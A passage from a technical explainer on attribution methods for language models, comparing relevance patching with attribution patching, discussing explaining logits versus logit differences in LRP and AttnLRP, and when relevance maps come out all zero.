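| | Relevance patching | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

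Across eight models and three kinds of component, relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. It did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it is uncertain how well the method works on larger models.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the LN-rule, passed relevance unchanged through activation functions, split it equally at gates, and used LRP-0 for linear layers. They used no special rule for attention, so the improvement again came from the other layers.

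In the LayerNorm example, the better estimate depends on how h2 changes. For class A, relevance patching uses the coefficients (−1.5, 1.5), while attribution patching uses the gradient, which is (0, 0). Lowering h2 from 3 to 0 reverses the order of the two neurons and changes the logit by −6. Relevance patching estimates a change of −4.5, and attribution patching estimates 0. Raising h2 from 3 to 5 doesn't change the logit, so attribution patching's estimate of 0 is right and relevance patching's estimate of 3 is wrong. A correlation over many components would also be the same if all the estimates were too large or too small by the same factor.

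Another experiment compared methods for finding the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Circuits found with relevance patching preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its path.

### A token's logit or a difference of logits

A language model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax, so the sign of a single logit carries no meaning. Relevance propagation still usually starts from the logit of the predicted token. LXT's *Quickstart*, the guide to the AttnLRP software, follows this convention for LLaMA but warns that GPT-2's mostly negative logits can flip the signs of a map, especially for short prompts.

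Suppose the predicted token has a logit of −100, its closest rival has −106, and the prompt has two words:

| Explained score | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted token | −60 | −40 | −100 |
| Rival token | −62 | −44 | −106 |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The map for the predicted token mostly explains the offset, so it shows both words as evidence against that token. The map of the difference shows that both words are evidence for that token over the rival, the second more strongly than the first.

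For GPT-2, the LXT guide suggests starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at each of the others, where N is the vocabulary size. This nearly removes the effect of an offset shared by all logits, since adding c to every logit changes the explained score by only c/N. The guide calls the method equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but, like contrastive LRP and unlike the softmax gradient, it gives every other token the same negative weight. According to the guide, no formal benchmark has tested the method yet.

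Explaining the difference between two tokens' scores is better for a specific question, but the user has to choose the second token. For example, a user can compare "likes" with "like" to study grammar, or with "hates" to study meaning. Ali and colleagues explained the difference between a film-review classifier's positive and negative outputs to look for gender bias. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, although some common Western male names pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive.

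### Whether these methods can return an all-zero map

LXT's example code doesn't clamp the logit, and the formulas of Ali and colleagues and of relevance patching don't clamp the score either, so a negative logit doesn't produce an all-zero map. Even a logit of zero usually gets a nonzero map, because software that multiplies the input by a modified gradient starts the backward pass from 1. For class C of the example network, whose logit is zero, such software would return (7, −7), while a version that starts from the logit itself would return zeros.

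An all-zero map can still arise if the user starts AttnLRP from a softmax probability instead of a logit and the model is almost certain of its prediction. The chosen token then has p ≈ 1 and every other output starts with no relevance, so the softmax rule gives q·(R − 1·R) = 0. Achtibat and colleagues recommend raising the temperature in this case, which means dividing the logits by a larger number before the softmax, but they tested AttnLRP only on logits.

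Zeros are often correct in relevance patching. A left-to-right model has identical activations for both prompts until the first word that differs, so every component before that word scores exactly zero.
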